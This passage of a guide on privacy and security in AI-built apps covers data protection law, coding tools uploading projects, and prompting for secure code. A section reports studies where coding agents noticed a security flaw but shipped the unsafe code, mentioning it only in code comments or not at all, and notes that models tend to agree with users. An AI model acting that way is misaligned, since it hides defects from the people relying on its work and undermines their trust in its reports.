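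A few days later Brunner, a patient there, tried the application and within half an hour could read and change every patient's data. All the access checks ran in the visitor's browser, and the database had no rules of its own. Brunner told the practice at once. The practice replied, in a message Brunner thought an AI had written, that it had added a login and replaced some keys.

The post is the only evidence for all this. Brunner doesn't name the practice or the AI tools, so outsiders can't check the account, and the post does not establish whether anyone else got in. Brunner, who is not a lawyer, believes the practice almost certainly broke Switzerland's data protection act and possibly professional secrecy law. The technical details are believable, because audits of AI-built apps keep finding the same missing checks.

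If the account is accurate, better code would have fixed only part of the problem. Even a flawless version, with a login and new keys, would have sent recordings of consultations to two companies without telling Brunner and kept patient records on an American server with no data processing agreement, the contract that limits what a hosting company may do with them. Listing the outside recipients before the first patient's record went in would have raised both issues.

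Other medical projects have been more careful. Nassehi's *Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care* describes a chatbot that a Norwegian doctor vibe-coded to question patients before appointments. It ran on a server set up to comply with the GDPR, and the project ended after about 20 patients had tried it informally. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a healthcare practice where coding agents wrote a platform for scheduling, payroll and help with notes. The practice gave the agents no access to real data and required a person to approve every change before it went live.

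### Which laws apply

Which rules apply depends on where the patients are, what kind of organisation runs the app and what data it holds. The five main rules apply in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Organisations in the EU that handle personal data, and those elsewhere that offer people in the EU goods or services or monitor their behaviour | Purely private or household use |
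| HIPAA (US) | Health insurers, claims clearing houses, and care providers that send insurance claims and similar transactions electronically, plus contractors that handle patient data for them | Most wellness apps, and clinics that never bill electronically |
| Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois) | Private organisations that collect face scans, fingerprints and similar data | Ordinary photographs, and data captured from patients in a healthcare setting |
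| Safeguards Rule (US) | Financial businesses other than banks, such as tax preparers and mortgage brokers | Ordinary shops and clinics |
| PCI DSS (worldwide) | Anyone who stores, processes or transmits payment card data | Every other kind of data |

The GDPR makes the clinic's list a legal duty. Under Article 5, an organisation may collect only the data it needs for its stated purpose and keep it only as long as it needs it. Article 9 bans the use of "special categories" of data, including health data, unless an exception applies. Treatment by a professional bound by secrecy is one exception and explicit consent is another, so the therapist's notes are lawful. An ordinary face photo becomes biometric data, which is also a special category, only when software processes it to identify the person. A clinic that moved from photographs to automatic face matching would therefore need an exception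 for that as well.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection "by design and by default". By default, an organisation must not make someone's data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless that person has acted to allow it. An app that lets anyone with the link open patient records seems to clearly fail this requirement. The duty falls on the organisation that decides what the data is for, which here is the clinic. The regulation's preamble only encourages software makers to design with privacy in mind. So if an app builder preselects the open link and the clinic's manager accepts it, the clinic is responsible under Article 25.

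Article 28 requires the clinic to have a contract with each company that handles data on its behalf (a "processor"), such as the hosting and messaging companies. Further rules apply if the data leaves the EU.

Parts of the GDPR may soon change, but the present text applies until the EU's institutions agree on a final one. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments agreed their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. The position would keep the current definition of personal data and clarify the rules on pseudonymised data, meaning records with the names replaced by codes, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

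The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). A clinic covered by HIPAA must sign a "business associate agreement" with each outside company that handles patient information for it. If an app builder or messaging company won't sign one, the clinic can't give it patient data. HIPAA predates modern AI, and *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) points out that the law doesn't directly address model training or prompt logging, so developers have to work out what its general rules require. The US health department proposed stricter security requirements in January 2025, and developers of medical apps should check whether they have taken effect.

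HIPAA may not cover a physiotherapist who takes only direct payment and never sends claims or similar transactions electronically, even though the physiotherapist's notes are as sensitive as a hospital's. State privacy laws may still apply, and so may the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

Illinois's biometric law requires an organisation to give written notice and get a signed release before scanning someone's face or fingerprints. The organisation must delete the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, though under a 2024 amendment a person scanned repeatedly can recover only once. The law would probably not protect the clinic's patients if the clinic scanned their faces,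 because of the healthcare exclusion. A gym using the same face-matching software would not have that exemption.

Taking card payments doesn't make the clinic a financial business, so the Safeguards Rule doesn't apply to it. The rule does cover a two-person tax office that vibe-codes a portal for its clients' documents. Firms with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers can skip several of the paperwork and testing requirements, but they must still follow secure development practices for software they build themselves. Compliance is difficult to show when nobody in the office has read the code. These firms must also generally dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve that customer.

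The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of card industry rules that businesses accept through their contracts with banks and payment companies. Version 4.0.1 came out in 2024, and the last of its phased-in requirements took effect on 31 March 2025. The standard bans merchants from keeping a card's security code, even encrypted, after the bank approves the payment, so the clinic's first version would have broken this rule. The clinic has far fewer requirements to meet if it sends patients to a payment page that the payment company runs.

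A manager who asks an AI to make these decisions may get an incomplete answer. In *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (Horstmann, Hong and colleagues, 2026), 30 software professionals looked for privacy problems in a fictional fitness app using their own knowledge, the web and ChatGPT-4. ChatGPT added by far the most entries to their lists, partly because some people pasted in its answers whole. The answers were clear but often generic, and they missed problems specific to the app. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) found that AI-written drafts of the risk assessment the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data often left out data minimisation, storage limits and people's rights over their data. Models newer than ChatGPT-4 may do better, but an AI can only assess what the manager tells it, and a manager who doesn't know about the error-reporting service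 won't mention it.

Most of these laws also set rules for reporting a breach, some with deadlines as short as 72 hours.

### Who answers for the app

Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. The clinic remains the controller even if it understood nothing about the software, and it has to answer to the regulator and to patients who seek compensation.

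The platform's legal role depends on what it does with the data. If it hosts the clinic's database, it is normally a processor with its own security duties, and patients may be able to claim against it if it breaches them. An AI company whose model only wrote the code, and which never received patient records, is normally neither a processor nor a controller. If the app sends the company recordings to summarise, the company becomes a processor for those recordings. If it then uses them for its own purposes, such as training, it generally becomes a controller too.

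Terms of service decide only how the customer and the provider split the cost. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The documents generally gave users the rights to the code and made them responsible for whether it was correct and legal. GitHub's terms for Copilot require users to ensure that its suggestions don't violate the law or anyone's privacy. Replit accepts no liability for the accuracy of content on its service, and its users must cover any loss that Replit suffers because of how they used the service. After a breach, the clinic could therefore owe money to the company whose tool wrote the faulty code.

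Replit's terms also let it use content published in public apps to improve its service, including by training language models. Read literally, those terms could cover patient details in an app that its owner left public by mistake.

The nine tools Treude covers don't include Lovable, Base44 or Grok Build, so a clinic using one of those three has to read its terms separately. Paid business contracts can be more generous than consumer terms. OpenAI offers some business customers protection against certain claims about what its models produce, but not if they ignored or switched off the relevant safety features.

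Treude argues that these terms suit a programmer who supervises every step but fit less well when an agent makes large changes on its own. They fit the clinic's manager even less, because they assume the user can evaluate the code.

The patients never agreed to these terms, so the terms don't bind them. If they won compensation from the clinic, the clinic could try to recover the money from the AI company. Under Anthropic's consumer terms in February 2026, it could recover at most $100 or the amount it had paid for the service, whichever was greater.

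## Keeping client data and keys out of the coding tool

The clinic's list of outside companies covers everyone who receives data from the finished app, but it omits the company that runs the coding tool. That company can receive patient data while the manager is still building the app. It doesn't need this data, because an AI can write a page that displays a patient's name without seeing a real name.

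### What leaves the builder's computer

The model behind a coding tool nearly always runs on the provider's servers, so anything it works on must be sent there. Gergely's article *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* explains that the agent normally sends its context window, which is the text the model is working with, including any code the agent has read. A manager who types only "the calendar is broken" may therefore also send the code the agent reads while looking into the problem.

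| What the provider receives | How it gets there | What it could be at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The manager types them | "Mrs Keller can't see her Thursday appointment" |
| Pasted records and screenshots | The manager adds them as examples | Ten rows of the patient spreadsheet |
| Files | The agent opens whatever looks relevant | An old appointments list left in the project folder |
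| Error logs | The manager pastes them, or the agent reads them | The phone number a patient was typing when the app crashed |
| Database contents | The agent queries the database and reads the answer | Fifty patients' notes, fetched to check one column |
| Whole folders | The tool uploads them in the background | Everything in the project, including old versions |

With an app builder, the project sits on the provider's servers from the start, next to the whole conversation that produced it.

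Coding tools don't usually send whole folders, and a tool can search a large project without doing so. According to Gergely, the coding tool Cursor indexes a project on the user's computer and sends only embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text), and its servers don't store the code.

Providers usually keep a copy of what they receive. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it. A provider's reviewers may read some of this material, a court can order the provider to preserve it, and a mistake by the provider can expose it to other customers.

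### A coding agent that uploaded whole projects

Grok Build refers to two products, the app builder on Grok's website and a command-line coding agent that works on a folder on the user's computer. Their maker, xAI, became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to KQED. That month, the independent researcher cereblab (2026) showed in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* that the command-line agent was sending entire projects to the company.

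The researcher recorded the agent's internet traffic while it worked on projects seeded with fake passwords and with marker files containing unique phrases. In one test, the prompt told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files. The agent uploaded the whole project anyway, with its full history of saved versions. The researcher could rebuild the project from the recorded upload and read the marker file word for word. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

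Another test used a 12-gigabyte project of random files. The model received about 192 kilobytes. Before the researcher stopped recording, a separate channel carried more than five gigabytes to the company's storage, nearly 28,000 times as much.

Turning off the setting "Improve the model" did not stop the upload. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the setting controls whether the company trains on a user's data, not whether the data leaves the machine. In the researcher's comparison, Claude Code and Codex uploaded no copy of the project. Google's Gemini uploaded none while idle, but a usage limit cut short its more realistic test.

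The agent also read a file of the kind programmers use to store keys and sent its contents to the company without hiding the fake passwords. Any cloud tool that opens such a file will probably send it to the model, but in this case the passwords also went into an archive meant for long-term storage.

The evidence for the uploads is strong, because the researcher published recordings that other people could check and the company changed its servers within days. The researcher notes that the tests don't show that the company trained on the files or that its staff read them, and that they didn't cover files that a project is set to leave out of its history. The evidence for a more serious case is weaker, because it comes from one user's account. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, mentions that this user reported running the tool in their home folder and watching it upload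 their password manager database, documents and photos.

By 13 July the same version of the program had stopped uploading. The company had changed a setting on its own servers, so users didn't need an update, and it could turn uploading back on just as quietly. It said it had never stored code from business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, and pointed everyone else to a privacy command in the tool. The researcher tested the command and found that it changed what the company kept, but the tool still sent the same data. Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then.

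On 15 July the company published the tool's code and admitted that, during the early beta, it had kept data by default for anyone without a zero-retention agreement. It also claimed to have respected the choice of users who disabled uploads. This claim is hard to reconcile with the test in which "Improve the model" was off, unless the company meant only users who opted out with the privacy command, which Gergely calls hidden.

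Willison found remnants of the upload functions in the published code, and they appeared to be disabled. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, shows that a section on the tool's privacy controls and a consent screen appeared on 28 July.

CyberInsider reported that, as of mid-July, the company had not disclosed what it had kept, for how long or from how many users, or whether it would notify them. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) adds that it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion.

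The saved history is the worst part for the clinic. If the manager had saved the patient spreadsheet into the project in the first week and deleted it in the second, the upload would still have included all 2,000 rows.

### Conversations that other Lovable users could read

On 20 April 2026, a researcher posting as @weezerOSINT reported that a free Lovable account let them read other customers' code, database passwords and conversations with the AI. One conversation contained names, email addresses and dates of birth, which the researcher's screenshots appear to confirm, according to *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026). The Stack quotes the researcher as saying that conversations are so revealing because people paste in error logs, discuss their business and share passwords.

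The researcher had reported the problem 48 days earlier, on 3 March, through HackerOne, a company that receives and sorts security reports for its clients. A later report came back marked as a duplicate. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) gives a longer delay, dating the start of the exposure to 3 February, 76 days before the fix, and the first report to 22 February, 57 days before the fix. HackerOne's staff closed every report without passing it on, because Lovable's instructions to them still described publicly visible conversations as intended behaviour.

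Lovable changed its public position twice in three days. It first said "We did not suffer a data breach", but admitted that it had explained "public" projects badly. That evening it said it had accidentally reopened the conversations in February while reworking its permission system. On 22 April it called its first answer dismissive. It said that it had fixed the problem within two hours of the public report, that private projects had never been affected, and that it was making existing public projects private. It was still checking which projects other users had viewed.

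The denial is hard to defend given Lovable's own account of events. The company had deliberately closed these conversations to other users during 2025, so a stranger who read one in March 2026 had access that Lovable didn't mean to give. Lovable had not yet established whether anyone apart from the researchers had used that access.

The word "public" caused much of the confusion. In Lovable's early days, every project on the free plan was public by default, and many users thought this meant only that people could visit their finished app. Lovable has separate settings for who can visit the app and who can open the project behind it, including the code and the conversation. New projects became private by default in November 2025, but older ones could still be public. This may be why the researcher could open a developer's older project but not one created in April, though the researcher attributed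 this to Lovable having protected only new projects.

A clinic manager could have restricted the booking app to invited patients but left the chat used to build it open to any Lovable user with the project link. If that chat included ten rows of the patient spreadsheet, those users could have read ten patients' details, even if the app itself was well built.

### What the providers promise

*Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of coding assistants' privacy terms. It scores five assistants on 14 criteria in three groups, using their policies, contracts, technical documentation and outside audits from mid-2025. An assistant gets 0 points for a criterion it doesn't meet, 1 for one it partly meets and 2 for one it fully meets. A legal expert and a data protection officer reviewed the criteria and set the weight of each group.

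| Group of criteria | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguards | 42.5% | Anonymised training data, access by role, encryption, filtering of keys and personal data, outside audits |
| Legal compliance and governance | 32.5% | Data processing agreement, consent for training, storage location, ownership of code, requests to see or delete data |
| Transparency and user control | 25% | Detailed opt-outs, openness about usage tracking, stated retention periods, a public description of the model |

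Google Gemini scored highest, at 89.25 out of 100, followed by Anthropic's Claude (81.88), GitHub Copilot (78.75), Amazon Q Developer (72.38) and OpenAI's GPT models (68). Four of the five left it to users to keep keys and personal data out of their prompts. One provider asked people in its policy not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". All except Claude trained on the work of consumer or free users unless they opted out.

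Some of this is now out of date. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumer conversations and coding sessions if users allowed it. It showed users the choice with permission already switched on, and extended retention to five years for those who left it on. Its business terms did not change. Losing one point on the scorecard's consent criterion would lower Claude's score to about 78.6, just below Copilot's, so small gaps between the scores don't mean much. AL-Maamari also marked OpenAI down because a court had ordered it to keep data that users thought they had deleted, but that order ended in autumn 2025.

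"Zero data retention" has exceptions too. Axios reports that Anthropic keeps data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, although it has zero-retention agreements with several business customers. *AI Privacy*, the privacy page of the code editor Zed, lists an exception for such models in Zed's own zero-retention arrangements with model companies. Under zero retention, OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and legally required reports.

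The bigger limit is that AL-Maamari scored documents and did not test what the tools do. Such a scorecard would have missed the Grok uploads unless a policy had described them. AL-Maamari also leaves out app builders such as Lovable, Replit and Base44, which a manager with no programming experience is more likely to use.

### Personal data the model already holds

A coding tool can also output real people's details that nobody entered into it. Language models train partly on public code, some of which contains names, addresses and passwords that programmers uploaded by mistake, and a model sometimes repeats them word for word.

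In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (May 2026), Ge, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They asked five models to write programs that handle personal data, and then tests for those programs. Such tests need sample data such as names and emails. The researchers screened out obvious placeholders, searched public GitHub code for the remaining values, and had two people judge whether each match was a real person's information.

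The researchers requested 6,000 test cases from each model and confirmed an average of about 106 leaked items for three OpenAI models (roughly 18 per thousand) and 80 for two DeepSeek models (roughly 13 per thousand). Identifying details such as names, emails and birth dates leaked most often, at about 25 per thousand, followed by passwords, keys and other secrets at about 12 per thousand, and private records such as medical and bank details at about 4 per thousand.

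These rates don't measure the risk in everyday use. The prompts included realistic fragments meant to draw out memorised data, which raises the rates, but the researchers could count only values still findable on GitHub, which lowers them. Because the companies don't publish their training data, a match doesn't prove memorisation, and a plausible name could match a real person by chance. The models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are well behind those in use in late 2026, and the study can't show whether newer ones do better.

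Even a small risk matters once the app sends messages. Suppose the clinic's AI fills the test database with sample patients and the manager then tries the reminder feature. If a sample phone number belongs to a real person, a stranger gets a text about a physiotherapy appointment. This could happen even if the AI made up the number at random.

### Building the app without real patients

The safeguards below are ordered by how much they depend on other people, starting with the least. If the manager uses only invented records, an upload like Grok's or an exposure like Lovable's reveals nothing about any patient. A contract with the provider protects patients only if the provider follows it.

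Synthetic data is therefore the first choice. The clinic needs perhaps 20 or 30 invented patients to build and test a booking app. The AI can invent them, as long as the manager tells it which phone numbers and email addresses are safe to use and never shows it real rows to imitate. A copy of the real records with the names removed is not a safe substitute. If the patients' ages span 80 years, there are about 29,000 possible birth dates, so roughly nine in ten of the 2,000 patients would have one that no other patient shares. Anyone who knows a patient's birth date could probably find that patient's notes.

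A safe test record for the clinic, using the fields that the manager decided to keep, looks like this.

| Field | Test value | Why this value |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Test Patient 14 | Nobody could take it for a real patient |
| Date of birth | 29 February 1960 | Invented, and an awkward date that may reveal faults |
| Phone number | 07700 900014 | It falls in a range that the UK regulator reserves for TV and film, so reminders reach nobody |
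| Password | A random one, used nowhere else | It opens no other account if it leaks |
| Appointment | Tuesday 10:00, Test Therapist B, follow-up | The therapist is invented too |
| Therapist's notes | "INVENTED NOTE 14: left knee, two exercises a day" | The wording is unique, so the manager can recognise it anywhere |
| Paid | No | Nothing goes to the payment company |

The unique note works like the researcher's marker files. If "INVENTED NOTE 14" turns up in an error log, in a reminder or on another patient's screen, the manager knows that notes are leaking. If the app later needs email addresses, the invented ones can safely end in example.com, which internet standards reserve for examples.

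To load the real records, the manager can give the AI the spreadsheet's column headings and one invented row, ask it to write an import page, and upload the real file through that page once the app has passed its tests. After that, the manager should make changes in a separate test copy of the app that still contains the invented patients, because an agent connected to the live database could read real notes every time the manager asks for a new button. Error messages from the live app can also contain patient details, so the manager should try to reproduce the error in the test copy and paste that message instead.

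The next safeguard is a new project folder that holds only the app. A coding agent can generally open whatever the person running it can open, so running it on the desktop or the clinic's shared drive gives it access to every file there. A separate user account on the computer, with no access to the clinic's files, is safer still. The Grok test showed that telling the agent to leave a file alone is not enough. If a real spreadsheet has ever been in the project, the manager should start a new project, because a deleted file remains in the saved history.

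The third safeguard is a separate set of test credentials. Payment companies generally offer test keys that accept fake card numbers and move no money, and the test copy should have its own database with its own password. A leaked test credential then exposes only 30 invented records. If a live key has ever been in a prompt, a project file or the saved history, the clinic should cancel it and issue a new one, even if the file has since been deleted. The Hacker News gave Grok Build users the same advice. A key can also leak through the published app, whatever the coding tool does.

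Fourth, the clinic should buy the tool on business terms. AL-Maamari found that business subscriptions consistently protected data better than consumer ones, often with a promise not to train on customers' data and little or no retention of prompts. The manager should look for a written no-training commitment, a stated retention period and a data processing agreement. If the tool runs on another company's model, that company's retention rules matter too. These terms cover only the clinic's own account, so they don't protect notes that a therapist pastes into a free personal account.

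### Confidential material and professional duties

For lawyers, clinicians and accountants, sending a client's details to a coding tool can itself be a violation, whether or not the provider trains on them. Under the American Bar Association's July 2024 formal opinion 512, US lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into an AI tool that learns from its users, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. US tax preparers who knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's return information without permission can face criminal penalties under section 7216 of the tax code, which has some exceptions for contractors. Clinicians covered by HIPAA need a business associate agreement, which consumer subscriptions typically don't include.

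The details vary by country and profession, but in every case nothing about an identifiable client should go into a coding tool, on any subscription. This rule is easy to follow, because building software almost never requires a real client's details. It also covers file names, since a document called "Keller divorce, draft 3" reveals the client and the nature of the case before anyone opens it. In one of the researcher's tests, the list of files that Grok Build prepared for upload included the names of files it had never opened.

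A fault that appears with only one real record is hard to debug without exposing that record. Someone entitled to see it should work out what is unusual about it, such as an apostrophe in the surname or a missing birth date, and create a record for an invented patient with the same feature. If the fault still doesn't appear, the practice can hire a developer who signs a confidentiality agreement and works on the real record inside the practice's own systems, with no AI tool connected.

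## Telling the AI to build securely

Once the clinic's manager has a list of fields and a set of invented patients, they can start describing the app to the AI. The wording affects how secure the code is. In the most relevant experiment so far, asking for production-ready code cut the rate at which old flaws came back by more than half, while a detailed technical prompt nearly doubled that rate.

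### Replaying 70 old flaws

After auditing 200 live apps, Deng and colleagues tested whether a different setup would have prevented the flaws they found. They randomly chose 70 of the flaws they could recreate, covering seven of their eight failure modes. They left out hallucinations, which are hard to reproduce. For each flaw, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again, without mentioning security. Then they checked by hand whether the same flaw or a similar one appeared.

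The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models, working in an ordinary coding agent from a short request like one a non-programmer might type. Seven other setups each differed from the baseline in one way. With three runs of every combination, there were 1,680 runs (70 × 8 × 3), or 210 per setup.

| Setup | Runs in which the flaw came back | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request adds that the code must be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
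| Agent has a security instruction set installed | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

The security instruction set is a ready-made file of security guidance, called a skill, that the agent can use on any project.

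With 210 runs per setup, chance could move a rate by about six percentage points either way, and probably by more, because three runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. The experiment therefore can't show whether the production-ready request or the instruction set works better, and the small gains from asking for well-structured code or a self-check may be due to chance. The four large differences from the baseline are much harder to explain by chance.

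The production-ready request helped most with unstated security rules, where flaws appeared in 4 of 66 runs, down from 16. It helped less when the agent had to clear an error message. The agent still weakened a protection in 7 of 27 such runs, compared with 13 at baseline, and the instruction set did no better. The instruction set also didn't help with security tasks that the AI postpones and forgets, which caused a flaw in 6 of 21 runs with or without it. Nobody has tested the two best setups together.

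### Why a detailed prompt did worse

The detailed prompt asked for the same features as the short one, yet it made flaws more common in all seven failure modes. After reading the agent's working records, Deng and colleagues concluded that the technical instructions made it follow the request more literally and use less of its own judgement about security. For example, the clinic's manager might copy a line from a forum telling the AI to load the appointments table and show the rows that match the patient's phone number. If the agent does exactly this, it may send all 2,000 patients' appointments to every visitor's browser and hide the rows that don't match.

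That explanation is plausible but untested, because no setup used an equally long prompt without technical content. Deng and colleagues advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand.

Adding detail to a prompt can also help, though. Andročec had Claude Code and Codex build their 100 web apps again with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as scrambling stored passwords and letting users reach only their own records. The paragraph cut the average number of scanner findings per app from about 20 to 13.5, with similar results for both agents. It described protections, whereas Deng and colleagues' detailed prompt covered how to build the feature but not the security problem.

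Apps built with the paragraph used about twice as many outside components, more than six each instead of roughly three. Serious findings in the code the AI wrote fell from 103 to 54, but serious warnings about known flaws in the components rose from 198 to 344. Among the Node.js apps (one of three technologies in the test), nearly all such warnings came through a few components for storing passwords, sessions and data. Twelve apps that used alternatives had no serious warnings. This suggests the alternatives may be safer but doesn't establish it, because the group was small and the agents chose the components themselves.

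The agents also treated the requirements as features to add. In 38 pairs of apps whose descriptions involved no users or accounts, 36 apps built with the paragraph included a sign-in or session component, compared with 17 built without it. A calculator that stores nothing is better off without such a paragraph, but the clinic's app needs a sign-in anyway.

Andročec's result gives little evidence about whether one patient can open another's notes. Most of the improvement was in problems such as missing browser protections and insecure default settings, which scanners find easily. Scanners have no information about who is supposed to see which records. Deng and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on patient access, because people checked each result for a specific flaw.

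### Stronger and newer models

The rate fell from 39.5% with the weak model to 25.7% with the middle one, but the strongest model's result differed from the middle one's by only a single run. All three models date from the summer of 2026, and more capable ones have come out since. Those newer models were tested on different tasks, so their rates aren't comparable with the replay's.

Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, a November 2026 test by a company that sells security tools, gives Claude Fable 5.2 the same security score as its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The score was the highest on the company's leaderboard after the company excluded 63 solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from its training data. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, published in October 2026, gave six leading agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities.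 The best model wrote code that both worked and was secure on only 25% of them.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, reports that Claude and GPT-6 lead a recent security ranking, but describes progress as slow. Models' ability to write working code has improved much faster. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, an independent study found that four models from the first half of 2026 solved 83% to 95% of their tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the newer models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to provoke. Checkmarx, a security company, paid for the study but says it did not influence the conclusions.

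Tasks like these cover places where code has already had security flaws, so the scores overstate how often everyday code is unsafe. They still give the manager no reason to think that subscribing to the best model removes the need for security instructions.

The code already in a project can also affect whether a model writes safe code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 programming tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one and unsafe in the other. On average, the models wrote safe code 35 percentage points less often when the similar code was unsafe. A one-sentence reminder about security narrowed the gap for every model without closing it. With the reminder, GPT-5.6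 Sol wrote safe code in every run when the similar code was safe, and in 68% of runs when it was unsafe.

The effect was much smaller when the agents built new web apps next to unrelated ones, where unsafe apps nearby lowered the score by about 3 points. The effect on an agent adding a feature to the clinic's app is probably somewhere in between, because the agent has to read the existing code to fit the feature in. Telling the agent to follow the project's existing style made the problem worse in both settings. If the manager knows of a flaw, the AI should fix it before adding anything else.

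### Noticing a risk without fixing it

Deng and colleagues also read the working records of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but delivered the unsafe code anyway, often adding a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the flaw. Users who don't read code would not see a warning left in a code comment.

Sun and colleagues looked only at each agent's final message and found even fewer warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in 11.8% of the cases where its code had it, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%. The other three models, including GPT-6 Astra, never mentioned it.

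When the researchers then asked three of the models to review the flawed code they had just written, the models identified the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. The self-check in the replay experiment hardly helped, possibly because it was part of the original request, whereas Sun and colleagues asked a separate question once the code was written. The two experiments also tested different kinds of flaws, which may explain some of the difference. Sun and colleagues asked only about code they already knew was flawed, so their figures don't show how often such a review raises false alarms. A separate review takes only one more message, so the manager should ask for one after every feature.

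### Ten decisions in one app

An app's security depends on many decisions. Suppose the clinic's app involves ten, such as who can open the notes and what happens after repeated wrong passwords. If each decision independently failed at the replay's baseline rate of 25.7%, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 5% (0.743^10). With the production-ready request, the failure rate is 11.0% and the chance rises to about 31%. On average, 2.6 of the ten decisions would be wrong at baseline and 1.1 with the request.

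These figures are only an illustration. Deng and colleagues chose flaws that had already occurred in real apps, so an ordinary decision may well be safer. The decisions are also unlikely to be independent, because an agent that checks permissions properly on one page will probably do so on the next. In the extreme case where all ten went right or wrong together, the chances of getting them all right would be 74% and 89%. But a real booking app involves more than ten decisions. The example still shows why a prompt that more than halves the failure rate can leave most apps with at least one flaw.

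### An instruction for the clinic's app

The manager could begin the project with this text.

> This app will hold real patients' health information. Make it ready for production, not a demo. Patients can see and change only their own contact details and bookings. Therapists can see their own calendar, and can read and write notes only for patients booked with them. Receptionists can see names, dates of birth, phone numbers, the whole calendar and who has paid, but never the notes. The manager can see what receptionists see, plus the log of who opened each record. Anyone who hasn't signed in can see only the sign-in and registration pages. Check these rules on the server every time someone asks for data, in old features as well as new ones. If something I ask for, or fixing an error, would weaken a rule, stop and ask me first. When you finish, list everything temporary or unfinished, and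 every outside component or service you added and why.

The second paragraph matters most, because only the clinic knows that receptionists shouldn't read the notes. The third is meant to keep the AI from adding a protection in one place but omitting it in others, and from clearing errors by weakening a check. It also requires the agent to stop when it finds a risk, rather than leave a comment. The last paragraph reveals postponed tasks and gives the manager a list of components to check for known flaws. Apart from requiring checks on the server, the text doesn't specify how to build anything.

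Agents lose track of earlier requirements as a project grows, so the manager should save the text in the project's standing instructions or, if the tool has none, repeat it with each new feature.

Nobody has tested this text. Some of its parts rest on separate experiments, while others, such as telling the agent to stop and ask, are only reasonable guesses based on how agents fail. Written rules don't guarantee correct code, as Tenzai's test showed. The same request can also give different results on different days. In the replay experiment, 22% of the combinations of flaw and setup produced safe code in some of the three runs and unsafe code in others.

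Asking the AI whether it followed the instruction is a weak check, partly because models tend to agree with their users. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) advises asking neutral questions that don't suggest an answer, and warns against treating the AI's agreement as proof that code is secure. Instead of "The notes are private now, right?", which encourages a yes, the manager can ask "Which users can open a therapist's notes, and what stops everyone else?", compare the answer with the rules, and test it in the app with invented patients. No setup in the replay experiment prevented all 70 flaws, and Deng and colleagues recommend treating apps built this way as prototypes that shouldn't be casually released to real users.

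## Controlling who can read the database

The clinic's manager has told the AI that patients may see only their own bookings and that receptionists may never see the notes. In many generated apps, a visitor's browser queries the database directly, so only the database can enforce those rules for the 2,000 patient records.

### Why the browser queries the database itself

In a traditional web app, a program on the server identifies the user and fetches the rows they are allowed to see, so the browser never accesses the database directly. Someone has to write, host and maintain that program.

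Supabase, a company that hosts databases, removes most of this work. It runs a PostgreSQL database (a widely used open-source kind) for each customer and creates an interface that a web page can query directly. Snap's *Securing your data*, a copy of Supabase's documentation on Snap's website, says this saves time because the builder doesn't need a back end just to pass queries and results between the browser and the database. The design suits app builders because the AI has to write only one program instead of two. *The Anatomy of a Lovable App* (2026), by the consultancy ML6, explains that Lovable generates the whole front end and connects it directly to Supabase.

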